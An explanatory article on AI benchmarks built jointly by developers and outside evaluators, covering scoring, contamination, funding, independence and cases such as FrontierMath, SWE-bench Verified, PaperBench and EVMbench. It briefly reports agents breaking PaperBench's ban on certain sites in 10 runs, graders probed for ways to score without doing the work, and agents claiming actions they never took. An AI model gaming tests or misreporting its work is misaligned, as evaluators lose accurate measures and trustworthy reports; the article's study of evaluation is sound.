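# AI capability benchmarks developed jointly by AI companies and outside evaluators

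## What a co-developed benchmark is

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and comparing it with other models. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, software repair, running a small business and much else. A model's developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores, which customers, investors, journalists and regulators read as evidence of its abilities.

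Developers write some AI capability benchmarks themselves, and outside organisations, called evaluators, write others. Evaluators include Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests whether AI systems can run businesses. A benchmark is co-developed when an evaluator and a developer have both shaped its tasks, environment or scoring, and it is then used to test the developer's own models.

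Anthropic and Epoch AI both use the word "partnered" for such work, but their arrangements have little in common. Andon Labs developed and published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, and according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Anthropic joined afterwards to run a real shop in its San Francisco office. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from the start. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned its 300 core problems and owns them.

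### The parts of a benchmark

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator writes 100 tasks to test whether AI models could schedule the work of a bicycle repair shop. Each task provides a week's repair requests and the mechanics' working hours, and the model has to produce a timetable. The environment is the simulated shop the model works in, with a calendar it can edit and customers who sometimes cancel. The harness is the software that connects the model to the shop and supplies the instructions, the tools (here, the calendar) and a memory for notes. The scoring rule gives a task one point if every repair meets its deadline and no mechanic has two jobs at once, and zero otherwise.

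*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), a proposed common language for benchmarks, expresses this in symbols. A benchmark is *B* = (*P*, *S*, *D*), where *P* is a program that fixes what goes in and what must come out, *S* is the scoring function and *D* is the dataset. A run is *R* = (*B*, AI), the benchmark paired with a particular AI system. In this notation, a score belongs to a run. The notation also raises the question of what counts as "the AI", because the bicycle-shop model is always tested inside some harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds of harness. An evaluation harness hands out the tasks, records the attempts and adds up the grades. An agent harness enables the model to act, so a test of an "agent" is a test of the model and its agent harness together.

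An older definition, by Raji and colleagues (2021), adds a third element to the data and metric: the combination is "conceptualized as representing one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities" (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). Somebody has to defend the claim that it represents them. A hundred timetables are a sample of what a shop manager does all year, so a model could do well on them and badly in a shop where customers telephone.

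The scoring rule needs the same care. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything the model wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can report that it booked a flight when the database has no reservation. If the bicycle-shop grader checks only the model's final message, it will give points for timetables the model never made.

Evaluators also choose how to turn the hundred grades into the figure that people quote. Models respond differently to the same task on different tries, so evaluators often run each task several times. They can total the tries in more than one way, and the same model can get different scores that are all accurate. Suppose a model gets every bicycle task right three times in four. Its score is 75% if evaluators count single attempts, about 42% if all three of three attempts must succeed, and about 98% if one success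 in three is enough.

Real benchmarks have many such settings. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of mathematics problems, the model may run Python code and must submit its answer as a short program. It has a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A correct answer earns one point. The problems can also change. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of them, so a score means little without the version number.

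### What can move a score

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. Suppose the bicycle-shop model scores 55% with a plain prompt. The tester then adds a tool that flags calendar clashes and gives the model more time to work, and the score rises to 78%, although the model itself has not changed. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that elicitation matters because nobody deliberately designs many of the abilities of large models, and people find out what a model can do only by trying different prompts and tools on it. Too little elicitation understates a model's abilities. It also makes a comparison unfair if a developer spends weeks tuning the harness for its own model and only an afternoon on its rival's.

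Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…", and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic made both changes before reporting the second score, so it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much of the gain came from fixing the test and how much from better elicitation. The case shows that a developer can help improve somebody else's benchmark, but the errors found here had lowered the developer's own model's score, and a company has most reason to look for errors of that kind.

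Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the evaluator posts its bicycle tasks and their solutions online, a later model may have memorized the timetables. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for a good score to indicate a general ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the intended concept. A model can fail the second condition even if no test items leaked. For example, if giving the longest job to the first mechanic on the list works in most of the tasks, the model may have learned that shortcut instead of how to schedule.

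The usual check on contamination is a held-out set, a group of test items that the developer does not see. Suppose the evaluator shares 80 bicycle tasks and holds back 20. A new model solves 72 of the shared tasks (90%) and 12 of the held-out ones (60%). If the two groups are equally hard, a model with a 90% success rate would score 12 or lower on 20 tasks less than once in a thousand tries, so contamination becomes a serious suspicion. A score of 16 would be weak evidence, since the same model would score that low or lower by chance about one time in eight. Small held-out sets therefore detect only severe contamination. Holding back only the answers gives less protection, because a developer with the questions can still work out the answers or train its model on similar problems.

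Keeping test items secret doesn't solve every problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI companies, customers and evaluators, and found that private test items narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper offers its stylised model as a source of hypotheses, but the reasoning also applies to the bicycle shop, where keeping badly chosen tasks secret would not make them better tasks.

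Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Once three models score 97%, 98% and 98% on the bicycle tasks, their order is mostly chance, and the evaluator needs harder tasks, which cost more to write.

Most readers see the result in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and risks. The bicycle-shop entry might read "78%". To interpret it, a reader would need to know the harness, the number of attempts, whether the developer had seen the tasks and who ran the test. Practice on these points still varies. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on which NIST, the American standards agency, sought comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

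### From the developer's own test to an outsider's

The bicycle-shop benchmark could be created in at least five ways. The table lists them from least to most outside control and describes the usual form of each, though contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tasks | Who pays | Who sees the answers | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it wishes |
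| Commissioned benchmark | Evaluator, to the developer's order | Developer | Both, except for any held-out set | Either, as the contract allows |
| Jointly authored benchmark | Both | Either or both | Both | Either or both |
| Evaluator's own benchmark, run with early access | Evaluator | Evaluator, sometimes with free use of the model | Evaluator | Evaluator, within the access agreement; often the developer too |
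| Evaluator's test of a public model | Evaluator | Evaluator, from its own funds or grants | Evaluator | Evaluator |

Anthropic's in-house tests for Claude Code, its programming assistant, belong in the first row. Anthropic first tested narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and used the results to improve the product. Outsiders have little reason to object to that, but they have more reason when a developer publishes a figure from such a test as evidence for customers.

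The developer and the evaluator share control of FrontierMath, a commissioned benchmark. OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions to all but a 50-problem held-out set, but Epoch AI is free to test any company's model on them and publish the results.

The nearest example of joint authorship is Project Vend, in which Andon Labs restocked the shop and played the wholesaler while Anthropic's staff were the customers. It tested one model in one shop with no fixed list of tasks, so it was looser than a proper benchmark.

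In early-access testing, an evaluator tests a model before release with the developer's permission. METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran its own software tasks on GPT-5 this way before OpenAI released the model in August 2025. The evaluator has its own tasks and keeps its own answers, but the developer decides whether the test takes place. An agreement normally governs the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the independence of the result.

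An evaluator that waits for the public release needs no special permission and pays to use the model like any other customer, but its findings come too late to affect the decision to release. It may still depend heavily on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classes AfroBench, a test in African languages, as "dependent innovation", meaning that the evaluator designs the test but cannot run or sustain it without resources that somebody else controls, such as computers or model access.

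### Who funds, who designs, who runs, who publishes

Different organisations may fund a benchmark, design it, run it and publish the results. A single scale from inside to outside the AI company is convenient, but it hides this division of work.

A developer may pay for a particular benchmark, as OpenAI did, or it may be an important customer of an evaluator that builds a benchmark on its own initiative. AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, a conference directory entry and so a weak source, lists AI laboratories as that company's main customers. Thurnherr and colleagues see a conflict of interest in any such dependence, since an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to please its customers. A statement that no developer paid for a benchmark can therefore be true but omit the evaluator's financial dependence on developers.

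Within design, Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the framework (the metrics, scoring and method of analysis) from authority over the content (the tasks and data). In the bicycle shop, a mechanic might write all 100 tasks while someone else decides that a repair one hour late scores zero. The second person may well have more influence on which model wins, but saying that outside experts "wrote the questions" omits that person's role.

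The organisation that designs a test may never run it. In a 2025 exercise among government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They also used documents to code twelve African evaluation projects, and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the computers, funds and model access were at most partially independent. Twelve projects is a small sample, but whoever can withdraw access to the model can end the test. Official guidance also separates the two jobs. The advice for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of those institutes, covers how to conduct evaluations but not how to build them. The jobs are harder to separate in practice because, as Thurnherr and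 colleagues point out, interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built.

Publication is the easiest of the four to misread, because an organization may publish scores it did not measure. Epoch AI's website carries scores for Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Andon Labs' first simulation, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives the benchmark's public leaderboard as their source. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that Epoch AI's collection includes both benchmarks the institute runs itself and results it gathers from elsewhere.

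Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose the test, run it, receive the same pay whatever the result, and publish without the developer's approval. Adan and colleagues add two practical conditions: the evaluator must be able to carry out and repeat the tests, and it must have the means to keep working over time. An evaluator can have some of these freedoms and lack others. One that takes a developer's money for the bicycle-shop benchmark keeps much of its independence if the contract fixes the fee in advance and lets it choose the tasks, run them on any model and publish the scores. Another may pay for everything itself and test a model before release, but need the developer's approval to publish anything.

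## Why developers work with outside evaluators, and why evaluators accept

Developers have plenty of staff who can write benchmarks, and bringing in an outside evaluator costs money, takes time and lets outsiders see results that may be bad. They do it anyway for four main reasons: existing tests stop being useful, some tests need specialists they do not employ, their safety policies require measurements they cannot yet make, and readers are more likely to believe a score if another organisation vouches for it.

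### What developers lack

Even very hard tests can become too easy for the best models in little more than a year. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI, a technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and that Epoch AI had declared the set saturated. A developer that wants to show further progress in mathematics then needs new problems, which few of its own staff can write.

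Launch announcements show the same turnover. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, and found that 71.9% had appeared within the previous three years. Saturation only partly explains this, because developers had also begun to advertise abilities that older tests did not measure. For example, all 12 strategic-planning benchmarks in the collection date from 2025.

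Specialists are scarce partly because the work requires two kinds of skill. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, the July 2024 announcement of a funding programme, explains that a strong evaluation takes both subject expertise and experience in coding and AI, and that few people have both. Anthropic wanted tests of knowledge that scientists acquire only through apprenticeship in a laboratory, such as how to rescue a failing experiment, and controlled trials comparing thousands of people with and without a model's help. A software company has no ready supply of such scientists or trial participants. A developer may also find it easier to use an outside evaluator's realistic environment than to build its own. Andon Labs, for example, already had a simulated vending business when Anthropic began working with it.

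Safety policies make the need for good tests more urgent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous abilities, defines AI Safety Levels, which set the precautions required for models with particular capabilities. The company can apply these rules only if it can tell when a model has reached a level. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that this was difficult. Many tests of hacking ability were too simple or had solutions online, and when models did well on a safety test, experts usually concluded that the result was not enough to worry them. Tests whose results experts disregard are not much use for deciding whether to release a model.

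The fourth reason is credibility. The trade publication BigDATAwire pointed out in *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) that developers often base their claims of superior performance on internal tests in controlled conditions. Anthropic had already argued in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that the industry needed effective testing by outsiders. How much credibility an outside evaluator adds depends on the terms of the work.

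### Anthropic's 2024 programme

The July 2024 programme asked for three kinds of proposals. The first was tests for the AI Safety Levels, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous operation, manipulation and deception by models. The second was broader measures of ability and safety, including tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students. The third was tools for making tests, such as software that would let a biologist who cannot program build one.

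Anthropic offered applicants funding on terms suited to the stage of their project and direct work with its specialists, including its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities. It said that evaluations usually took several iterations to refine and that its staff would help shape the work. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the application page that successful applicants would first spend a few weeks on a pilot. If that went well, Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Evaluators could also distribute or sell their tests to governments, researchers and other AI laboratories.

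Anthropic was therefore offering both to buy the evaluator's work and to advise on its design. The right to sell elsewhere improved the arrangement, because an evaluator with several buyers depends less on each one, and the same test could then be used on other companies' models. But The Stack could not establish how Anthropic planned to share what it bought.

The programme's results are largely unknown. Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the evaluators it funded, so outsiders cannot tell how many pilots led to purchases or whether any of the tests influenced a release. Although the programme is good evidence of what a leading developer thought it lacked in 2024, it provides very little evidence that paying outsiders solved the problem.

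Anthropic offered different terms in 2026, when it announced $5 million for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. This research measures a model's effect on people rather than its abilities, but the terms are still relevant. Grantees must release their evaluations as open-source projects, which any developer can use. According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, a typical grant is between $500,000 and $1.5 million, Anthropic may not veto or delay findings, and grantees must disclose the funding in everything they produce. Anthropic still has some influence over design. It chose the subject, and its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives applicants criteria for a good test, such as penalising needless refusals as well as harmful answers. This advice is sensible, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests because the company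 sells a chatbot.

### Private tests and public scores

Some evaluators are companies that use the developers' models in their own products. Cognition, a start-up, makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software and runs partly on models from Anthropic and other suppliers. It also has a private benchmark, Junior Dev, which contains problems a junior programmer might face, mostly changes to existing code. Cognition's president, Russell Kaplan, told The Information in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had asked the company to run the benchmark on their models before release.

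The developers get more than a score. Cognition measures how quickly an agent finishes and reports specific weaknesses, such as trouble with questions that involve a lot of text. It also has a commercial reason to make the test realistic, because it has to choose models for Devin. When it designed Devin to do well on SWE-Bench, a popular public test of software repair that uses only Python, Devin got no better at real tasks. Public tests like this also suffer from contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a version of the same test, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder.

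Cognition's private feedback looks trustworthy, since a customer gains nothing by telling a supplier that a bad model is good. Its public ranking is harder to assess. Kaplan said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on Junior Dev, followed by OpenAI's models, but outsiders cannot inspect the problems. Cognition also buys from Anthropic, whose model came first, and makes its own models. The ranking may still be right, and Cognition was at least willing to publicly rank some suppliers' models below a competitor's.

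Developers choose which of their results to include in a launch announcement. Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark named in such announcements and found 231. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer comparing two new models would often have found few tests in common.

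Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others put it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Known errors did not seem to deter developers. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that published papers contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came after that report.

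Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Just over half of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the collection. The researchers see a growing trend, but a single year of announcements cannot establish one, because companies may stop mentioning their older tests. Developers were probably also involved in more than these 36 benchmarks, since the count is based on who created a benchmark and could easily miss a test that a developer paid an outside institute to write.

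Some of the fragmentation has innocent explanations. The releases included image, audio and video models, which need different tests, and Chinese and Western developers serve different markets. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, where developers often report less flattering or more technical results, so their study shows how companies advertise models but doesn't cover everything they measure.

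### What evaluators get, and from whom

Money is the obvious reason for an evaluator to accept. A good benchmark is expensive for a small organisation. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, invited applications for work on capability tests in its *Request for Proposals*, and under a related call it recommended $517,693 over two years for one benchmark of data-science tasks. The evaluator also has to pay for every attempt a model makes at the tests. Developers can offer free use of their models or computing credits, as Anthropic does for its wellbeing grantees.

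Epoch AI has described its finances in more detail than most evaluators, though without giving amounts. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), the institute's director, Jaime Sevilla, explains that it is funded by philanthropy and by fees from clients, who have included Google, British government bodies and an electricity research institute. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients, and it spends the profit on public data and reports. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath is part of this income. Epoch AI's other work for developers such as Google can also create a conflict of interest, a risk that Dave and colleagues note for evaluators in general.

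Evaluators can get money for a benchmark from a charity, but only the developer can give them access to a model before release. In June 2025, Epoch AI was still deciding whether to do work that involved such access. Sevilla thought it would improve the institute's expertise, but he worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from publishing what it learned. That could cancel the benefit, because the institute's purpose is to inform the public.

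Early access also brings an evaluator publicity. METR, a non-profit, published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the day Reuters reported the model's launch. An evaluator that must wait for the public version will publish later, when fewer people are paying attention. The benchmark itself may also bring publicity. Epoch AI calls FrontierMath its best-known work, and a small institute can use such a reputation to attract staff, donors and more clients.

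Many evaluators also want to affect what developers do. Epoch AI prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially governments, although it takes no position on whether AI progress is good. Early access gives evaluators concerned with safety a chance to influence a release. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should let the team see far more than a customer could.

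Public information does not show what share of evaluators' income comes from the few largest developers. Neither the conference directory's entry on Andon Labs nor Epoch AI's account of its clients gives a percentage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators depend on developers for more than income. Developers usually decide what evaluators test, how much they can see, how long they have and what they may publish. The pool of qualified evaluators is also small and overlaps with the developers' own staff, so the two groups tend to share friends and have similar ideas about which risks matter.

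Kalkar and colleagues compare this market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. A developer that can choose among evaluators has similar power. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and so have a stake in how the market develops. Their comparison is an argument about incentives and does not prove that any AI evaluator has softened a result. One difference from credit ratings is that anybody with the test items can repeat a test once the model is public, which must discourage gross exaggeration. That protection is much weaker when the items are private, as they often need to be.

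Evaluators funded by charities can avoid taking money from the companies they test, but charities have preferences too. Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks required that they be relevant to global catastrophic risk. An evaluator that relies on such grants may be free to criticise OpenAI but much less free to study, say, whether a model can do a shopkeeper's accounts.

### What an outside name is worth

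An outside evaluator's name on a result adds information only if the evaluator could have published a bad one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is good at bookkeeping, and that a good model would pass the evaluator's test 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. If the evaluator always publishes what it finds, a reported pass should raise the reader's confidence to about 82% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If the evaluator would report a pass regardless of the result to keep the developer as a customer, the reader's confidence should stay at 50%, however distinguished the evaluator is.

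A developer's veto over publication does less obvious damage, because it can hide how many tests took place. If readers know that the developer arranged exactly one test and that the evaluator scored it honestly, a published pass still justifies 82% confidence, because the veto could only have hidden a failure. But readers rarely know the number of tests. Suppose the developer arranged five and announced one pass. A weak model would pass at least one of the five about 67% of the time, so even if the evaluator reported every result honestly, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 60%.

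Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks developers highlight appear in only one developer's announcements, which leaves companies ample room to choose flattering ones. Their data do not show how often companies ran a test and left it out because they disliked the score.

A company can also pay for an outside evaluator's name and get less credibility than it hoped for. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, and Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that this had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI was respected and its problems were very hard, but readers also wanted to know who had access to them.

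Developers can offer evaluators better terms. The wellbeing grants came with a promise not to veto or delay findings, which deals directly with suppression, although a grantee hoping for a second grant may still word its findings cautiously. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access like that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing have already put the independence of that work in doubt. More access makes an evaluator better informed, but its involvement reassures the public only as far as it can share what it learns.

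### Practical necessity or marketing

The main argument for joint work, given in Anthropic's account of its 2024 programme, is that outside specialists know the subject and the developer's staff know how models behave, so by trading revisions they can produce a better test than either could alone. Some tests also require access to a model before its release, or dangerous knowledge that a company should not make public.

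Baack and colleagues call the benchmarks that reach the public "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to tell a story of progress to improve their market position. They argue that the scientific and promotional uses of benchmarks have become difficult to separate, particularly among tests published in 2025.

Good tests can sometimes be made without joint work. The most widely highlighted benchmark of 2025 came from a school competition, and a charity could pay university researchers to build data science tests without a developer's help. The argument that joint work is the only practical option is much more convincing for a trial that needs an unreleased model, or for a test of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

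The marketing view is persuasive about launch announcements, which is where the evidence for it comes from. It is less persuasive about work like Cognition's private feedback, because customers never see most of it. A developer may want a difficult test so it can improve its model, and then publish the score only if it looks good. Both motives can be present in the same company, and often in the same benchmark, so readers can learn more by asking who could have stopped a bad score from being published than by guessing why the developer wanted the test.

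## Who does what when a benchmark is built, run and maintained

A benchmark has about eight stages: choosing what to measure, writing the tasks, checking them, building the environment and harness, running the models, scoring the results, publishing them, and later repairing or retiring the test. OpenAI has described three projects in which it shared this work with outsiders. Because all three come from one company, they are better evidence of what can go wrong at each stage than of how often it does.

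For SWE-bench Verified (2024), OpenAI had software developers screen programming tasks that other researchers had published. PaperBench (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate recent research papers, and those papers' authors helped with the marking schemes. OpenAI made EVMbench (2026) with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, to test whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.

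### Choosing what to measure and writing the tasks

In these projects, the AI company mostly supplied the reason for the test, and outsiders supplied the material it was built from. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could do software engineering unaided, because its policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, treats this as a sign of risk. Outsiders had already built SWE-bench from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the tests that came with each eventual fix. A model receives the report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies the tests, which it cannot see.

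OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some SWE-bench tasks were difficult or impossible for reasons unrelated to a model's ability, so scores were too low. That is a serious fault in a safety test, because a company could decide that a model is harmless based on bad questions. Fixing the fault would also raise OpenAI's scores, so the company had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to fix it.

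For PaperBench, OpenAI chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference held in 2024. Its choice was affected by needing the authors' help. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removed papers if at least 75% of the authors worked for commercial laboratories or in countries that made cooperation unlikely. Other filters removed work that needed several machines or new data from human volunteers. OpenAI then approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can replicate research that fits on one computer and whose authors were free and willing to work with OpenAI. A model's score may be weak evidence of how it would handle the large experiments that AI companies run themselves.

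Two of OpenAI's research engineers drafted each marking scheme. They divided a paper's results into ever smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 pass-or-fail items across the 20 papers. After several rounds of internal review, one of the paper's authors checked the scheme under a formal agreement and answered questions about anything unclear in the paper. OpenAI gave the models those answers as a supplement to the paper. Starace and colleagues reasonably call the schemes "co-developed", but OpenAI wrote the first draft, and a reviewer is more likely to correct a draft than to question its structure.

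EVMbench's tasks came mostly from Code4rena, which runs competitions where auditors race to find flaws in smart contracts. Some came from a security review of Tempo, a blockchain that CoinMarketCap's *OpenAI Launches EVMbench To Test AI in Smart Contract Security* describes as the joint work of Paradigm and the payments company Stripe. Paradigm therefore supplied tasks from its own product. It is unclear how the partners divided the rest of the work. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) uses "we" for adapting old exploits, writing graders and building the harness, and clearly credits Paradigm only with providing expertise for quality control. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* also uses "we" for building the benchmark, and thanks OtterSec, a security firm, for help with the website's interface.

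### Checking the tasks

Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check particular fixes, so they had no reason to allow for other good solutions. In one task, a model had to produce a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the problem report.

OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python to look for such faults in 1,699 tasks. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test the recruits. Three people then rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major fault.

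This rule eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 left, including as many as possible that would take a programmer more than an hour. GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the filtered version. OpenAI argued that it had not simply made the test easier, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. This is reasonable evidence, although the difficulty ratings were the reviewers' estimates.

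Many bad tasks remained anyway. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its later models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% had serious faults, usually tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution or checked for features the task description did not mention. That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true total could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

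Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, partly because three people had checked every one. A reviewer who reads a task once can easily miss a hidden requirement, but the same task looks suspicious when a strong model has failed it repeatedly. Developers can supply those attempts at little expense, which is a good reason to involve them in checking. However, an audit of tasks that models fail will not find tests so lax that wrong answers pass, and those errors inflate developers' scores.

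EVMbench had specialist reviewers from the start, but outsiders still reported mistakes within two weeks. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security reviews, examined a subset of the tasks and concluded that at least four flaws marked as high severity could not be exploited. If OpenZeppelin is right, agents lost marks for ignoring those flaws and gained marks for reporting them.

All four came from the Tempo tasks. OpenZeppelin had examined only audits from after August 2025, to avoid material that models might have memorised, and few of EVMbench's tasks were that recent. The result may therefore make Paradigm look worse than it should, since the review does not show that the older tasks were any better. It does show a drawback of new material. Although such material is less likely to be in a model's training data, fewer people have had the chance to dispute it. OpenZeppelin also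 had its own interests, since it was preparing AI security products.

### Building the environment and running the models

A good answer can fail because the test environment is badly built. Some of SWE-bench's tests failed because the software around them was hard to install correctly, so OpenAI and the original authors built a new harness that gives each task its own isolated copy of the software it needs. This helped but didn't fully solve the problem. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers. Two organisations can therefore publish scores for "SWE-bench Verified" that cover slightly different sets of tasks.

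The environment also has to prevent cheating. For EVMbench, OpenAI attacked its own graders to find ways an agent could earn marks without doing the work. PaperBench's agents needed the internet to download software, so OpenAI gave them access but prohibited certain sites, including those hosting the original authors' code. A program searched the records of the runs for prohibited addresses, and people reviewed what it found. Agents broke the rule in 10 of 646 runs, and OpenAI gave those runs zero.

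Whoever runs the comparison also needs access to competitors' models. OpenAI wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in PaperBench but could not finish testing it because Anthropic limited how fast customers could use the model, so the published comparison has the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The PaperBench paper does not suggest that Anthropic did this deliberately. A developer depends on its rivals for access to their models, as an outside evaluator does, but has no such trouble with its own.

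Who can repeat the work depends on its cost. Starace and colleagues estimated that running o1, an OpenAI model, once on PaperBench's 20 papers cost about $8,000, plus $66 per paper for grading. OpenAI also released a cheaper version that skips running the experiments, but scores on it correlated only weakly with scores on the full test.

Outsiders could afford to rerun EVMbench's tasks. OpenAI had generally tested each model in the harness made by that model's developer, so *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) expanded the test from 14 combinations of model, harness and settings to 26. The best detection score rose only slightly, from 45.6% to 47.5%, but the rankings changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as the best at exploiting flaws. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.6 only the day before EVMbench appeared, so its absence from OpenAI's results is not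 a sign of bias. But a ranking that can be overturned by one new model or a different harness is a poor basis for claims about which company leads.

### Scoring

SWE-bench's scoring is automatic because its tests either pass or fail. PaperBench has no such tests, and an expert could need tens of hours to mark one attempt, so OpenAI used its own o3-mini model as the judge. OpenAI compared several judges with human markers on five partly completed replications. o3-mini scored 0.83 on a measure that penalises both wrongly given and wrongly withheld marks. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random marking scored 0.49.

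OpenAI's o3-mini was therefore marking work by other OpenAI models and their competitors. The published results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 came second with 13.2%. But Claude's lead might have been larger under a different judge. The check on the judges could not settle this, because it used sample replications that people had prepared, either from scratch or by altering the original code. It measured o3-mini's overall accuracy, not whether o3-mini was equally accurate on work by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Marking the same attempts with judges from two companies would be a simple way to find out.

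EVMbench uses programs to check whether an agent has exploited or repaired a flaw, and a model to decide whether a written report describes the flaw in the answer key. Peng and colleagues compared three models in that role and found the marking 99.2% accurate. This suggests that the marking follows the answer key reliably, but the comparison didn't test whether the key itself is correct, so it would not catch the four flaws that OpenZeppelin disputed.

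### Publishing, repairing and retiring the test

Outsiders could find the faults because OpenAI released the public tasks or marking materials in all three projects. It also released the developers' ratings of SWE-bench tasks, including the ones it had discarded. PaperBench also has a held-out set, but here OpenAI hides the items from everyone else. This may help OpenAI detect contamination, but it gives outsiders no independent check on OpenAI's own scores.

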